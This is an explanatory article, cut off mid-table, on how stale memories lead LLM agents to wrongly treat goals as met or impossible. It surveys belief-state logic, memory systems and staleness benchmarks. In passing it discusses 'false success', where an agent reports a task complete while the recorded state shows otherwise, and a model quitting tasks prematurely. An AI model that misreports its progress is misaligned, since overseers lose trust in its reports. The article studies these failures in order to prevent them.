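# Stale beliefs in agents with memory: how outdated evidence makes goals look met or impossible

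## How an agent concludes that a goal is met or impossible

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the agents of 2025 and 2026, a large language model usually chooses the actions, which are tool calls such as running a command, reading a file or sending a request to a server. Early agents worked in a single session. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, describes later ones that make progress across many sessions, possibly over days or weeks. Such an agent cannot observe everything all the time, so it acts largely on what it remembers, while other people and programs keep changing the things it remembers. A stale belief is one that was well supported when the agent formed it but that a later change in the world has made false.

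Stale beliefs are especially harmful when an agent decides whether to keep working. It may stop because it believes it has met its goal, or give up because it believes the goal is impossible.

In a constructed example, an agent wrongly concludes that one task is done and another is impossible. It has three days to move twelve services (separate programs, each with its own data) to a new database. For some of them, it must upload a rebuilt program to a package registry, the server from which other machines fetch software. On the first day it notes "service 4 migrated, tests pass" and "package registry refuses uploads". Both notes are accurate at the time. By the third day, a colleague has moved service 4 back to the old database and the registry works again, but nobody tells the agent. It relies on its notes, so it counts service 4 as finished and leaves the uploads undone.

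### What the agent carries from step to step

At each step, a program around the model, usually called the harness, assembles a text containing the goal, some record of earlier steps and the latest observation. The model reads this text, called its context, and produces an action. The harness executes the action, adds the result to the record and repeats the process. The model retains nothing between calls, so information from earlier steps reaches it only through the record. Memory here means everything the agent carries forward, in any form.

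In the simplest design, the agent rereads its whole history before each action. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives ReAct, an agent design from 2023, as the foundational case. But histories grow long, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns that models may retrieve information less precisely from longer contexts. Many designs therefore select what the agent rereads. They summarize the history, sort it by subgoal, or let the model move material in and out of an external store. *FlowState* (2026) lists further variants, including reusable reflections on past experience and graphs that link memories.

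*Remember When It Matters* (2026) is concerned with information that should shape an agent's next action but no longer does. The kinds it lists are task requirements, facts about the environment, previous attempts, diagnoses of failures, intermediate discoveries and open subgoals. A stale belief is the opposite problem. The note about the registry is a failure diagnosis that still shapes the agent's actions two days after it should have stopped.

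All these forms of memory hold evidence about the past. Luo and colleagues object that even a well-organised context of this kind remains "a transformed record of historical evidence" and is not an estimate of how the world is now.

### The world and the agent's estimate of it

The standard definition of such an estimate comes from research on planning under uncertainty. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, begin with a robot in a large office building. Its moves sometimes fail, and it sometimes takes a corridor for a corner, so it never knows for certain where it is. They separate the state of the world, which the robot cannot see directly, from the robot's belief state, a probability distribution over all the states the world might be in. In symbols, the belief state at step t is

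b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t)

where s_t is the hidden state and h_t is the history of actions and observations so far. After an action a and an observation o, the agent computes its new belief b′ from the old belief b:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world moves from state s to s′ when the agent takes action a, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a leads to s′. The denominator makes the updated probabilities sum to one. The agent first uses T to predict how likely each state is after its action, then reweights each state by how likely the observation would be in that state.

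Their small worked example has four squares in a row, with the goal on the third. The other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. An agent starts out thinking squares 1, 2 and 4 are equally likely, moves east and does not see the goal. It should now assign those squares probabilities of 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities become 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly sure it is on square 4, but still assigns a probability of 0.264 to being elsewhere.

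The note "service 4 migrated" leaves out that remainder. This resembles remembering only the most probable state, an option that Kaelbling et al. consider and find insufficient. An agent that does this can't tell when it is lost enough to stop and ask for directions. The note also has no equivalent of T, so it doesn't change between observations. In a proper belief state, the probability that service 4 is still on the new database would fall during that time, at a rate that depends on how often colleagues roll things back.

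A language-model agent does not compute this formula, and nobody could list every possible state of a company's servers. Luo and colleagues' agent approximates it by keeping a structured written description of the relevant things and their condition, with a source and a degree of confidence for each entry. It also keeps one list of what it still has to find out and another of what it still has to accomplish. If such an agent accepted the day-one note without checking it, service 4 would be missing from both lists.

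### When an agent may drop a goal

For a belief to end the work, there has to be some rule about when the agent may let a goal go. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, wrote such a rule in formal logic, and its core is the persistent goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a slightly different version. An agent x has a persistent goal p, held for a reason q, when

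- x believes that p is false,
- x wants p to be true at some point, and
- x goes on wanting this until it believes that p is true, or believes that p will never be true, or believes that q is false.

Their formula, with ◇ for "at some future point" and □ for "from now on", is

(BEL x ¬p) ∧ (GOAL x ◇p) ∧ (UNTIL [(BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p) ∨ (BEL x ¬q)] (GOAL x ◇p))

Each of the exits begins with BEL. Whether p is in fact true, or in fact unreachable, appears nowhere among them.

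The exits for success and impossibility also require different evidence. One good observation can support BEL p, which concerns the present, but no observation can cover every later moment, which is what BEL □¬p concerns. A refused upload on day one shows only that the registry refused it that day. To conclude that "these packages cannot be published", the agent has to assume that the obstacle will last, and the note doesn't record that assumption. Levesque and colleagues describe the same kind of inference with two drivers, where B follows A until B knows the way home. When A makes a turn, B could wrongly conclude that A is no longer able to lead, and make other plans.

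In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) describe three kinds of agent that differ in when they drop an intention. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.) A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved the intended end. A single-minded agent also drops the intention if it no longer believes that the end is possible. An open-minded agent keeps the intention only while the end remains one of its goals.

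The single-minded exit condition is ¬BEL(optional ◇φ), meaning that the agent does not believe φ can still come about. In this logic an agent believes something only if it holds in every world the agent considers possible, so one such world without a path to φ is enough to release the agent from its commitment. Read literally, the condition is met when the agent merely doubts that φ is possible, whereas a persistent goal requires it to be convinced that φ is impossible. The open-minded exit condition mentions goals rather than beliefs, but it still depends on belief because another axiom lets an agent have as a goal only what it believes it could achieve, so an agent that loses this belief also loses the goal.

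Rao and Georgeff also prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe it has achieved what it intended, assuming that no agent holds an intention forever. To prove that the agent actually achieves it, they have to add an axiom that whatever the agent believes is true, and they concede that real agents will often fail to satisfy this axiom. A further theorem assumes that the agent's beliefs survive its own actions, which they think reasonable "in a world free of surprises", but an agent may work alongside a colleague who can roll back a service unexpectedly.

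Later de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, built blind commitment into a programming language called GOAL. An agent in this language has a set of beliefs Σ, a set of goals Γ and rules for acting. Each ordinary action produces an updated set of beliefs Σ′, and the language then deletes every goal that the new beliefs entail:

Γ′ = Γ \ {ψ ∈ Γ : Σ′ ⊨ ψ}

An agent abandons an unmet goal only through an explicit drop action. It updates its beliefs, Σ, from a specification of what an action does, without having to check the world first. One example in the paper is an agent that buys books online. If the specification of the payment step includes "the book is now bought", paying removes the goal whether or not the order went through. The language also bars an agent from adopting a goal that it believes it has already achieved. If a user asked such an agent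 to migrate service 4 again, it would not adopt the goal until somebody removed its false belief that the migration was done.

Most language-model agents have no axiom of this kind in their code. They stop when the model writes a final answer instead of another tool call. The model writes that answer from its context, so here too the decision to stop depends on what the agent believes about the world, even if those beliefs are wrong. Some early stops are unrelated to the goal. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, would wrap up tasks prematurely as it neared its context limit. Correcting that agent's beliefs about the task would not have helped, and Anthropic changed the harness instead.

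### Two errors, and why they last

Since the exits depend on belief, the agent can take either of the main ones by mistake.

| Error | What the agent believes | What is the case | Day three of the migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| False satisfaction | The goal is met | The goal is not met | The agent skips service 4, which runs on the old database |
| False impossibility | The goal, or an action it needs, is out of reach | It is available | The agent does not try the registry, which accepts uploads |

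False success is an agent's report that a task is complete when the recorded state shows otherwise. It differs from a mistaken belief that a goal is met (false satisfaction) or impossible. An evaluator can count false successes by comparing reports with the final state of the system. To show false satisfaction, the evaluator also needs some evidence of what the agent believed when it stopped.

Both errors tend to last because an agent that has stopped makes no observation that could correct them. The same can happen while the agent is working on something else. On day three, it may make hundreds of observations while working on services 9 to 12, but none of service 4. The agent's own work does reveal the opposite mistakes. If it wrongly believes service 4 still needs moving, it will open service 4 and find it on the new database. If it wrongly believes the registry works, it will try an upload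 and get a refusal. These mistakes still waste time, and running a migration twice could do real harm.

Blind commitment helps only when an agent wrongly believes that a goal is impossible. A blindly committed agent keeps trying the registry, so it finds out when the registry recovers, though only after many failed attempts. It gives up a goal only when it believes it has succeeded, so a false belief that the goal is met still makes it stop.

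In the early logic, Levesque and colleagues assume for simplicity that an agent which comes to think a goal unachievable "never changes his mind". Shapiro and Brewka drop this assumption in *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs*, and to their knowledge were the first to do so. Their agent gives up a goal it believes impossible but may take it up again if it later revises that belief. It can do this because it keeps what others have asked of it separate from the goals it is pursuing, and recomputes those goals from the requests, by priority and within the limits of what it believes possible. A request remains stored until the requester cancels it. Agent builders today can easily copy this by marking a subgoal as blocked instead of deleting it. However, the goal returns only after the belief has changed, and nothing in the framework makes the agent check whether the goal is still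 impossible.

Other people can also correct the mistake. In Levesque and colleagues' account of teams, a member who privately concludes that the shared goal is met or impossible takes on a new goal of telling the others, so that partners can rely on each other to learn when their effort is being wasted. Telling the others also gives someone who may know better a chance to correct a mistaken conclusion. If the agent had posted "service 4 done, moving on" to the team on day three, the colleague who rolled the service back could have replied.

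### Goals to reach and goals to keep

Whether the agent has made an error over service 4 depends on the kind of goal it has. If it has an achievement goal, which requires bringing a condition about once, it met that goal on day one and is not responsible for the rollback. If it has a maintenance goal, which requires keeping a condition true over a period, it has been failing since the rollback. Whoever ordered the migration probably wanted something in between, with all twelve services on the new database at handover.

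The persistent goal and the goals of the GOAL language are achievement goals, and they fit such an order badly. Shapiro and Brewka sketch a test for goals that the agent believes it has achieved, under which a goal stays active only while the agent believes that the condition has been false ever since the goal was last requested. Suppose the agent learns on day three that service 4 was on the new database on day one but has since left it. The goal stays dropped because the condition held for a while. Without a new request, the goal would return only if the agent learned that the day-one migration had never worked. The test therefore helps when a belief was false from the start, but not when it was true and became outdated. A new request would restore the goal, as would restating it to include the time at which the condition must hold.

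When an agent has a maintenance goal, believing that the condition holds now gives it a reason to do nothing for the moment, but not to drop the goal. False satisfaction then means that the agent is still running, and nominally still monitoring the condition, but fails to act when it should. The logic of the period treated maintenance goals as a side issue. Rao and Georgeff remark that their axiom against endless deferral also makes agents eventually drop these goals, and they suggest restricting the axiom to avoid this.

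### Beliefs that are false for other reasons

If the note about service 4 is false on day three, it may have been false from the start rather than stale. The day-one tests may have connected to the old database by mistake and passed even though the service had never moved. The tests may have failed, and the agent misread a long output as a pass. Or the agent may have run the migration command, expected it to work and written "migrated" without running any test. That last belief is an unchecked prediction, which is also what a GOAL agent stores whenever it updates its beliefs from the specification of an action.

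These cases need different remedies. The first requires a test that connects to the right database, and the unchecked prediction requires an observation straight after the command. Rereading the saved test output can expose a misreading but not a stale belief, because the output from day one is genuine and fully supports the note. To discover that the belief is stale, the agent has to check service 4 again. All the cases look alike in the note, so a person judging the agent's work afterwards can tell them apart only if the original output still exists, with the time at which the agent obtained it.

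## Recording evidence so that its age can be judged

A note such as "service 4 migrated, tests pass" is easier to judge on day three if the memory entry separates the observation from the conclusion and records the observation's time and source, the version observed, and the conditions that applied. The migration agent's two notes might then look like this.

| | Service 4 | Package registry |
|---|---|---|
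| Observation | All 212 tests passed; the service gave the new database as its connection | The upload of service 7's package failed with "temporarily unavailable" |
| Conclusion | Service 4 has moved | The registry was not taking uploads |
| Time observed | Day one, 14:10 | Day one, 16:32 |
| Source | Saved test output and the command that produced it | Saved server response and the upload command |
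| Version observed | Configuration revision 61 | Registry release 5.2 |
| Conditions | Live service, not the test copy | The agent's own account, one package, one attempt |

The registry's exact message matters because "temporarily unavailable" is a reason to try again later, while "permission denied" would be a reason to ask somebody for access. The original note, "package registry refuses uploads", could describe either error.

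The agent can often use the version field to check quickly whether a result is out of date. If service 4's configuration has gone from revision 61 to revision 64, somebody has changed it since the tests ran, and the agent has a reason to run them again. An unchanged revision is weaker evidence that the results still hold, because a colleague could have redirected the database address without touching the configuration.

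*Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, separates when something happens (valid time) from when the memory records it (transaction time). The two differ whenever news arrives late, for example if the agent reads on day three about a rollback that happened on day two. *Time and Space* (2026) adds that a memory's timestamp does not specify the period during which the fact in it is true. For example, the tests show that service 4 was on the new database at 14:10 on day one, but not how long it stayed there.

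### What a summary leaves out

Many memory systems store a model's rewording of the original material, and small changes of wording can remove the signs that a fact may not last. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) measured one such change in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, using pairs of statements that differed only in the form of the verb. One example is "I am working at Corvida", which suggests that the job may be temporary, and "I work at Corvida". In 210 of 381 pairs, the three models that wrote the notes made changes like "is working" to "works" and left the other statement alone. They never made the opposite change. The same loss appeared in all 11 models tested and in three memory systems, Mem0, Graphiti and Letta. The agent's note that the registry "refuses uploads" could have begun as "is refusing uploads".

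The effect on later behaviour is less clear. GLM-5.2 acted without asking the user on 64% of the notes that said "works" and 40% of those that said "is working". Gemini 3 Flash showed a smaller gap, another model acted without asking more often on the "is working" notes, and others showed no difference. Panthi and colleagues recommend keeping the user's own wording as evidence for later readers.

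Repeated rewriting can do more damage. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) studied agents that kept compressing their past runs into a written memory. Their performance rose briefly or levelled off, then declined, sometimes below that of the same agents without memory. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell sharply on 19 puzzles, all of which it had solved without memory. The comparisons used the same underlying experience, so the rewriting was probably the cause. These memories held general lessons rather than facts about a changing world, so the result is only indirect evidence about stale beliefs.

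A memory can avoid the problem by leaving the original text alone. *SLICE-Mem* (2026) changes an entry's status to outdated or redundant but never rewrites it. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe a commercial memory service that stores raw messages and data as "episodes". A model extracts facts from the episodes into a separate layer, and links run in both directions between each fact and its source. (Whether agents follow such links is another matter.)

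### Four ways to handle a newer entry

Suppose the colleague had announced the rollback on day two in a channel the agent's memory records. The memory now holds both "service 4 runs on the new database" and "service 4 runs on the old database". On day three, the agent searches its memory for which database service 4 uses. Most memories use similarity search, which turns the question and the entries into lists of numbers and returns the entries closest to the question. Both entries mention service 4 and a database, so they match about equally well.

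A builder can deal with this in four ways:

- **Keep everything.** Both entries stay, and small differences in wording decide which comes first.
- **Rerank by date.** The memory finds the best few matches and puts the newest on top. The older one follows it.
- **Overwrite.** When an entry arrives, the memory decides whether it concerns a fact already in the store, and if so replaces the old entry.
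- **Invalidate.** The memory makes the same decision but marks the old entry as no longer valid and keeps it.

Graphiti, the open-source engine behind Zep, records four times for each fact: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when Graphiti stored it and when Graphiti marked it as expired. A model compares each new fact with related stored facts. When two contradict each other over the same period, Graphiti invalidates the old fact by setting its end date to the start date of the new one.

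*StaleBench* (Murshed, November 2026) compared these designs on 892 facts from Wikidata, such as an athlete's team or a politician's office, each of which changed at least once between 2010 and 2020. It used 424 facts for tuning and 468 for testing. The test facts entered the memory as 995 statements in date order. The questions then asked for the current value without naming it, as in "Which team does S currently play for?" Wikidata's dates determined the right answer.

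When every entry was kept, similarity search ranked an outdated value first on 53.0% of the questions. The table also gives results for Qwen2.5 14B, a language model that answered from the top five entries.

| Policy | Entries stored | Current value first | Old and new both in top five | Model correct, no dates shown | Model correct, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 995 | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
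| Rerank by date | 995 | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
| Overwrite if entries are similar enough | 513 | 85.9% | 13.7% | 87.4% | 92.9% |
| Overwrite if full names match | 467 | 97.2% | 0.0% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

When the memory could reliably match entries, marking old entries invalid did as well as overwriting them on the search measures. It ranked the current value first on 97.2% of questions and never mixed old and new values, but it required storing all 995 entries.

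Most of reranking's success comes from facts that changed only once. On the 45 test facts with three or more values, it put the current value first only 53.3% of the time. The tuned reranker reordered only the two best matches, which may not include the current value when the store holds three.

### Why a model misreads old and new entries together

Reranking doubled the share of correct first results, so the current statement was usually at the top of the list, but Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell from 55.8% to 32.9%. The model tended to answer with the last statement in the list, and reranking had moved the outdated statements there.

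Murshed confirmed this by building the lists by hand. Qwen2.5 14B answered 99.1% of questions correctly when given only the current statement, 85.0% when one outdated statement came before it, and 31.4% when the outdated statement came after it. Order affected GLM-4.6 much less (63.7% and 59.2%), but its accuracy fell a good deal in both cases.

Another comparison used two policies that returned the same top result for all 468 questions, but only one allowed older versions of the statement in the lower results. Qwen2.5 14B answered 98.3% of the questions correctly without the older versions and 32.7% with them. GLM-4.6 dropped from 97.9% to 68.4%. The two policies would have scored the same on a test that measured only how often the top result was current.

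Showing the year beside each statement removed almost all of the difference. Qwen2.5 14B then scored 98.3% under both policies, and GLM-4.6 scored 97.2% and 95.7%. So an agent can keep its whole history if it shows the model a trustworthy date for every entry.

Telling a model the order of its evidence may protect it less than this suggests. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements at a time and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. One statement always gave the latest version of the fact in question. When the other three were unrelated, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B both answered all 74 questions correctly. The researchers then replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact, and accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and 87.8% for Qwen3. In all 50 new errors, the model gave the obsolete value.

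The test was hard because its updates are invented and often contradict general knowledge. In one case, the obsolete statement correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the "latest" statement names Thomas Kyd. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have chosen the obsolete value because it was familiar. Both studies also used open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, and Qwen3's smaller loss suggests that newer models may do better.

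Retrieving more evidence did not help either. In a separate test by the same researchers, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the retrieved evidence grew from 64 to 512 tokens (word fragments), even though that evidence always included the latest statement.

### When the memory confuses one fact with another

Overwriting and invalidating both depend on correctly identifying which entries concern the same fact. A missed match leaves the old entry alongside the new one, while a false match discards or invalidates good evidence about something else. For example, "tests pass on service 4" and "tests pass on service 14" are nearly identical, and a memory that merged them would lose what the agent knew about service 4.

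This happened often when Murshed's memory judged matches by similarity alone. Of the 995 incoming statements, 482 overwrote something, and 73 of those overwrote a different fact. For 26 facts, no entry survived. Invalidation would keep the wrongly retired entries, so somebody could restore them, but until then they rank below the entries that displaced them. With the same similarity rule, invalidation scored slightly lower than overwriting (82.1% against 85.9%) and stored about twice as much.

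Keeping everything avoids this risk because it merges nothing. Reranking also preserves the evidence, but it can place a newer entry about something else first. Reranking raised the share of questions with the wrong fact in first place from 0.6% to 2.6%.

Short names make matching much harder. In the main test every statement repeats its subject's full name, whereas real logs tend to introduce a thing once and abbreviate it afterwards. Murshed therefore shortened later mentions wherever possible, for example from "Marcelo Ebrard" to "Ebrard". These are the shares of questions with the current value first:

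| How the memory matches entries | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|
| Exact full name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Similarity of whole statements | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| GLM-4.6 decides | 84.6% | 45.9% |
| Approximate spelling, against a list of subjects | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| The same, applied to the question as well | 98.9% | 83.1% |
| The same, with a table of short names | 99.4% | 91.2% |

Most of GLM-4.6's errors were failures to merge entries that belonged together. Unlike the spelling-based methods, it had no list of subjects to work from, so the comparison doesn't show that language models are generally bad at this task.

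An agent that works on software has an advantage here, because services, files and servers usually have exact identifiers. The harness can avoid much of the guessing by writing the identifier into each entry and looking it up when the agent asks a question. The live service and its test copy must still have different identifiers.

A memory that overwrites in order of arrival will replace a new fact with an old one if the old report arrives last. When Murshed delivered the final two versions in the wrong order for half of the facts, the score for exact-name overwriting dropped from 97.2% to 48.6%. For each affected fact, the memory then held only the outdated entry, with no conflicting entry to reveal the error. Overwriting only when the incoming entry has a later date kept the score at 97.2%, but the score fell to 48.8% when Murshed scrambled the dates. *SLICE-Mem* retires an entry only if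 the timestamps establish a strict order. None of these methods deals with forged dates.

### What Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem did

Murshed also ran 150 of the facts through three memory systems that developers use. The test was small and used only one model, Qwen2.5 14B, to answer from the retrieved results, but it exposed faults that a builder would not expect from the systems' descriptions.

Mem0 release 0.1.118 uses a model to compare each new fact with similar memories and then add, update or delete memories. In that role, Qwen2.5 14B made 149 updates and 31 deletions, but many updates relabelled a memory without changing its text, so the top memory gave the current value on only 57.3% of questions. The newer release, 2.0.11, only adds memories. It turned 329 statements into 857 memories, and the top memory gave the current value on 48.0% of questions. The model answering from these memories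 was right 72.0% of the time with the older release and 62.7% with the newer one.

Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains the change on the grounds that overwriting sometimes erased key information, and that knowing a user moved from New York to San Francisco is more useful than knowing only the present city. On LongMemEval, a test of long-term memory, Mem0's score for handling updated facts rose from 79.5 to 93.6. On BEAM, which was run with histories of a million tokens, Mem0 scored 35.7 for resolving contradictions, its lowest score in ten categories. Murshed found that neither release returns the dates between which a fact held, so a developer can't simply show those dates to the model.

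The new Mem0 also stores the agent's own statements, such as "I've booked your flight for March 3", and gives them the same weight as other facts. This fills a gap, but it also means that an agent's unchecked predictions count as much as its observations.

Graphiti, by contrast, correctly detected most changes, with 157 invalidations for 179 replaced facts, but its default search returned invalidated facts together with valid ones. The current value came first on 34.7% of questions, compared with 46.0% for plain similarity search on the same statements. Putting valid facts first raised this to 83.3% and the model's accuracy from 59.3% to 89.3%. Zep's date filters are an optional search setting, so builders have to know to turn them on. Cognee, another memory system, also doesn't yet filter closed facts out of its search results, according to its documentation.

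LangMem, from the company LangChain, has a model add and update memories, with deletion off by default. When that model was Qwen2.5 14B, the answering model got 83.3% of questions right. With GLM-4.6, a stronger model, the figure fell to 61.3%. GLM-4.6 had merged the statements into career histories, and about a quarter of the top memories mentioned years after 2020, though none of the statements did. It had added its own knowledge to the store, and nothing there distinguished this from the recorded evidence.

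For comparison, Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a published method in which a model rewrites or deletes stored entries whenever related news arrives. When GLM-4.6 made the edits, the answering model reached 98.0%, the best result of the four. When Qwen2.5 14B made them, ERASE deleted entries about unrelated subjects, and the search could no longer find any version of 13.3% of the facts.

All these designs choose among records already in memory. If nobody reports the rollback of service 4, there is no newer entry to rank above the old one or invalidate it. The recorded dates can also mislead. According to Zep's documentation page *Facts*, Zep infers when a fact began from the wording and date of the message, and shows a fact with no known end as lasting until "present". It would therefore show service 4 on the new database from day one to the present, although the agent last looked on day one. Zep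 cautions that its dates do not establish that a fact is true. An entry that gives the time of the last observation would be less misleading.

### Memories that cite their source

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, is designed to catch unreported changes by checking a memory against its source before using it. GitHub (2026) gives the example of a rule that an API version number must match in three files. The memory entry holds the rule, the reason for remembering it and a citation to the relevant line in each file. Before applying the rule, the agent is supposed to read those lines in the current version of the code. If they contradict the memory or no longer exist, the agent is encouraged to store a correction. If they still support the memory, it can store the entry again with a new date, which shows when an agent last confirmed the fact.

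GitHub also deletes entries that go unused for 28 days, and a successful check may restart the count. The check is especially important for facts that Copilot learned from proposed changes that developers later abandoned, because the code may never have matched them.

GitHub tested the system by planting false memories whose citations pointed to irrelevant or missing code. It reports that the agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the entries, but gives no counts. In a trial with real users, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not. Positive feedback on code review comments was 77% with memory and 75% without. Both comparisons set memory against no memory, so they don't measure how much the citation checks contributed. Measuring that would take a trial in which both groups had the same memories and only one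 group checked the citations.

A citation can also support less than the entry claims. The three lines can show that the version numbers match today, but not that they must match. Users' personal preferences are even harder to verify, and GitHub lets Copilot judge whether a preference still applies.

The migration agent would need to cite commands as well as lines of code. For the registry, it would cite the upload command, and repeating that command on day three would show that uploads work again. For service 4, it would cite the test command. GitHub found that reading a few cited lines added no significant delay, but rerunning 212 tests for each of twelve services would take considerably longer.

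## Noticing that new evidence overturns an old belief

On day two of the migration, a colleague writes in the team's channel that invoices are loading again because she has put billing back on last week's configuration. Service 4 belongs to billing, and last week's configuration points to the old database, so the note "service 4 migrated" is now false. Her message mentions neither service 4 nor a database, so a memory that matches entries by name would store the message and leave the note unchanged. To catch the problem, the agent has to infer from her message that service 4 is using the old database again.

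### New information and a changed world

Logicians distinguish between revising beliefs and updating them. An agent revises its beliefs when it learns more about a world that has stayed the same, and updates them when the world has changed (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992). In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, Katsuno and Mendelzon argued that the standard rules for revision needed drastic modification before they could describe an update.

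*A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024) gives an example in which the same new fact leads to different conclusions. An agent stands outside two rooms, A and B, each with a light that comes on when something moves inside and then stays on. The agent believes the lights are either both on or both off, then discovers that the light in B is on.

- **Revision.** The agent learns this from a photograph of room B, and it knows that nobody has entered either room. Since the lights match, the light in A must be on too.
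- **Update.** The agent watches a robot enter room B. The robot would have triggered the light in any case, so the agent learns nothing about room A.

Konieczny, in *Dynamics of Beliefs*, describes revision as selecting among possible worlds and update as moving each possible world to the nearest one that fits the news. If (A, B) gives the state of the two lights, the agent starts with (on, on) and (off, off). Revision discards (off, off), which conflicts with the photograph. Update keeps both possibilities and changes (off, off) to (off, on). In symbols, for an old belief φ and a new fact μ,

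revision: mod(φ ∘ μ) = min(mod(μ), ≤_φ)

update: mod(φ ⋄ μ) = ⋃_{ω ⊨ φ} min(mod(μ), ≤_ω)

Here mod(μ) is the set of worlds in which μ is true, and min picks the closest-ranked worlds in that set. Revision uses a single ranking, ≤_φ, based on the old beliefs as a whole, while update uses a separate ranking, ≤_ω, for each world ω the agent thought possible.

Suppose the migration agent moved services 4 and 5 with one script and has not checked the result, so it believes that either both moved or neither did. If it finds that service 5 never left the old database, it should conclude that the script failed and service 4 is still there too. But if service 5 is in the old database because a colleague moved it back this morning, the agent has no reason to think service 4 is there as well. An agent that mistakes a failed script for a colleague's change will fix service 5 and overlook service 4.

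The same distinction limits when an agent should prefer the newest record. Konieczny reports an argument by Delgrande, Dubois and Lang that when all the reports concern an unchanging world, the agent should weigh them by reliability, not recency. If service 4's tests pass at 14:10 and fail at 14:15, and nothing changed in between, both results describe the same state, and the agent should find out which run to trust.

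Some researchers doubt that revision and update are fundamentally different. Bonanno models both in one framework and finds that the rules for revision are a stronger version of those for update. This agrees with an earlier result by Peppas and colleagues that, for a fixed set of starting beliefs, the two are much the same. Friedman and Halpern (1994), in *A knowledge based framework for belief change part II*, object that Katsuno and Mendelzon's account of update depends on strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

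Neither formula determines which operation applies, which is the harder problem for a builder. In Bonanno's example, the agent knows whether anything entered the rooms. But an agent that reads only "service 5 is on the old database" has to find out when the service was put there, for instance from the configuration's history.

### Withdrawing what rested on the old belief

An agent that corrects one belief may still hold other beliefs that it derived from the old one. Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, deal with this by storing the reasons for each belief. Doyle (1983) later called "reason maintenance" a less deceptive name for them. Such a system tracks whether a belief has support, and a well-supported belief can still be false.

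Each reason, or justification, lists beliefs the agent must hold and sometimes beliefs it must not hold. A belief is "in" while at least one of its justifications is satisfied, and "out" otherwise. Here is a chain from the migration.

| Belief | Justification | After the agent records the rollback |
|---|---|---|
| A. Service 4 passed its tests on the new database on day one | Saved test output | In |
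| B. Service 4 runs on the new database | A, and no known rollback | Out |
| C. Nothing uses the old invoice tables | B | Out |
| D. The old invoice tables have a backup | Backup log | In |
| E. The agent may delete the old invoice tables | C and D | Out |
| F. The new database is running | B, or service 5 connected to it today | In |

The rollback removes the only justification for B, so B goes out. C depends on B, and E depends on C, so they go out too. If the agent had not recorded these dependencies, it could correct its note about service 4 and still delete the tables that service 4 is using. A stays in because the tests did pass, and F stays in because it has a second justification.

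The system keeps the beliefs that are out, along with their justifications. If the agent learns that the rollback concerned a different service, it withdraws the rollback record, and B, C and E come back in. If it learns instead that the day-one tests had connected to the wrong database, A goes out too, and so should any other conclusion drawn from those tests.

The citations in GitHub's memories are justifications of this kind, though only one step deep. A longer chain works only if somebody has recorded every link. In the example, the agent also needs a record that service 4 was rolled back, but the colleague's message mentions only billing and last week's configuration. Nobody could list all such connections in advance, but a language model might be able to supply them from general knowledge.

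### Changes that nobody states outright

In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (May 2026) test whether models notice when new evidence overturns an old belief. Their benchmark has 400 scenarios about the users of a personal assistant. In each, a user says something that supports a belief, and a later remark implies that the belief is false without denying or correcting it. Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict.

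In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same attribute. For example, a user first gives Seattle as their home, then in a later conversation brings up arranging the utilities at a new Portland apartment. In the other half, the later remark concerns a different attribute but still conflicts with the earlier one. A user might say they cycle to work every day and later ask how to recover from a broken leg. The second remark is about health, but it means the user can't cycle to work for a while.

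Language models wrote the scenarios, and the researchers reviewed them all. Each remark sits in its own conversation within a history of 50 conversations and about 150,000 tokens. The other conversations are about unrelated things. The benchmark tests each scenario with three separate queries, 1,200 in total:

- **Direct question** (state resolution). Does the user still commute by bike? A correct answer recognizes that this may no longer be so.
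- **False premise** (premise resistance). Since the user enjoys cycling to work, can the assistant recommend a new scenic route for tomorrow? A correct answer challenges the premise or takes the injury into account.
- **Ordinary request** (implicit policy adaptation). The user has a meeting at the office tomorrow and asks for the best way to get there. A correct answer suggests something a person with a broken leg can do.

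Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded the answers. It agreed with human graders on 95.8% of a sample of 240, and most of its errors were good answers that it marked wrong.

In each pair of figures in this table, the first is for conflicts about the same attribute and the second is for conflicts that spread from another attribute. The plain models received the conversation history directly, while LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems built around GPT-4o mini.

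| System | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% / 69.0% | 30.0% / 14.0% | 71.0% / 55.0% | 55.2% |
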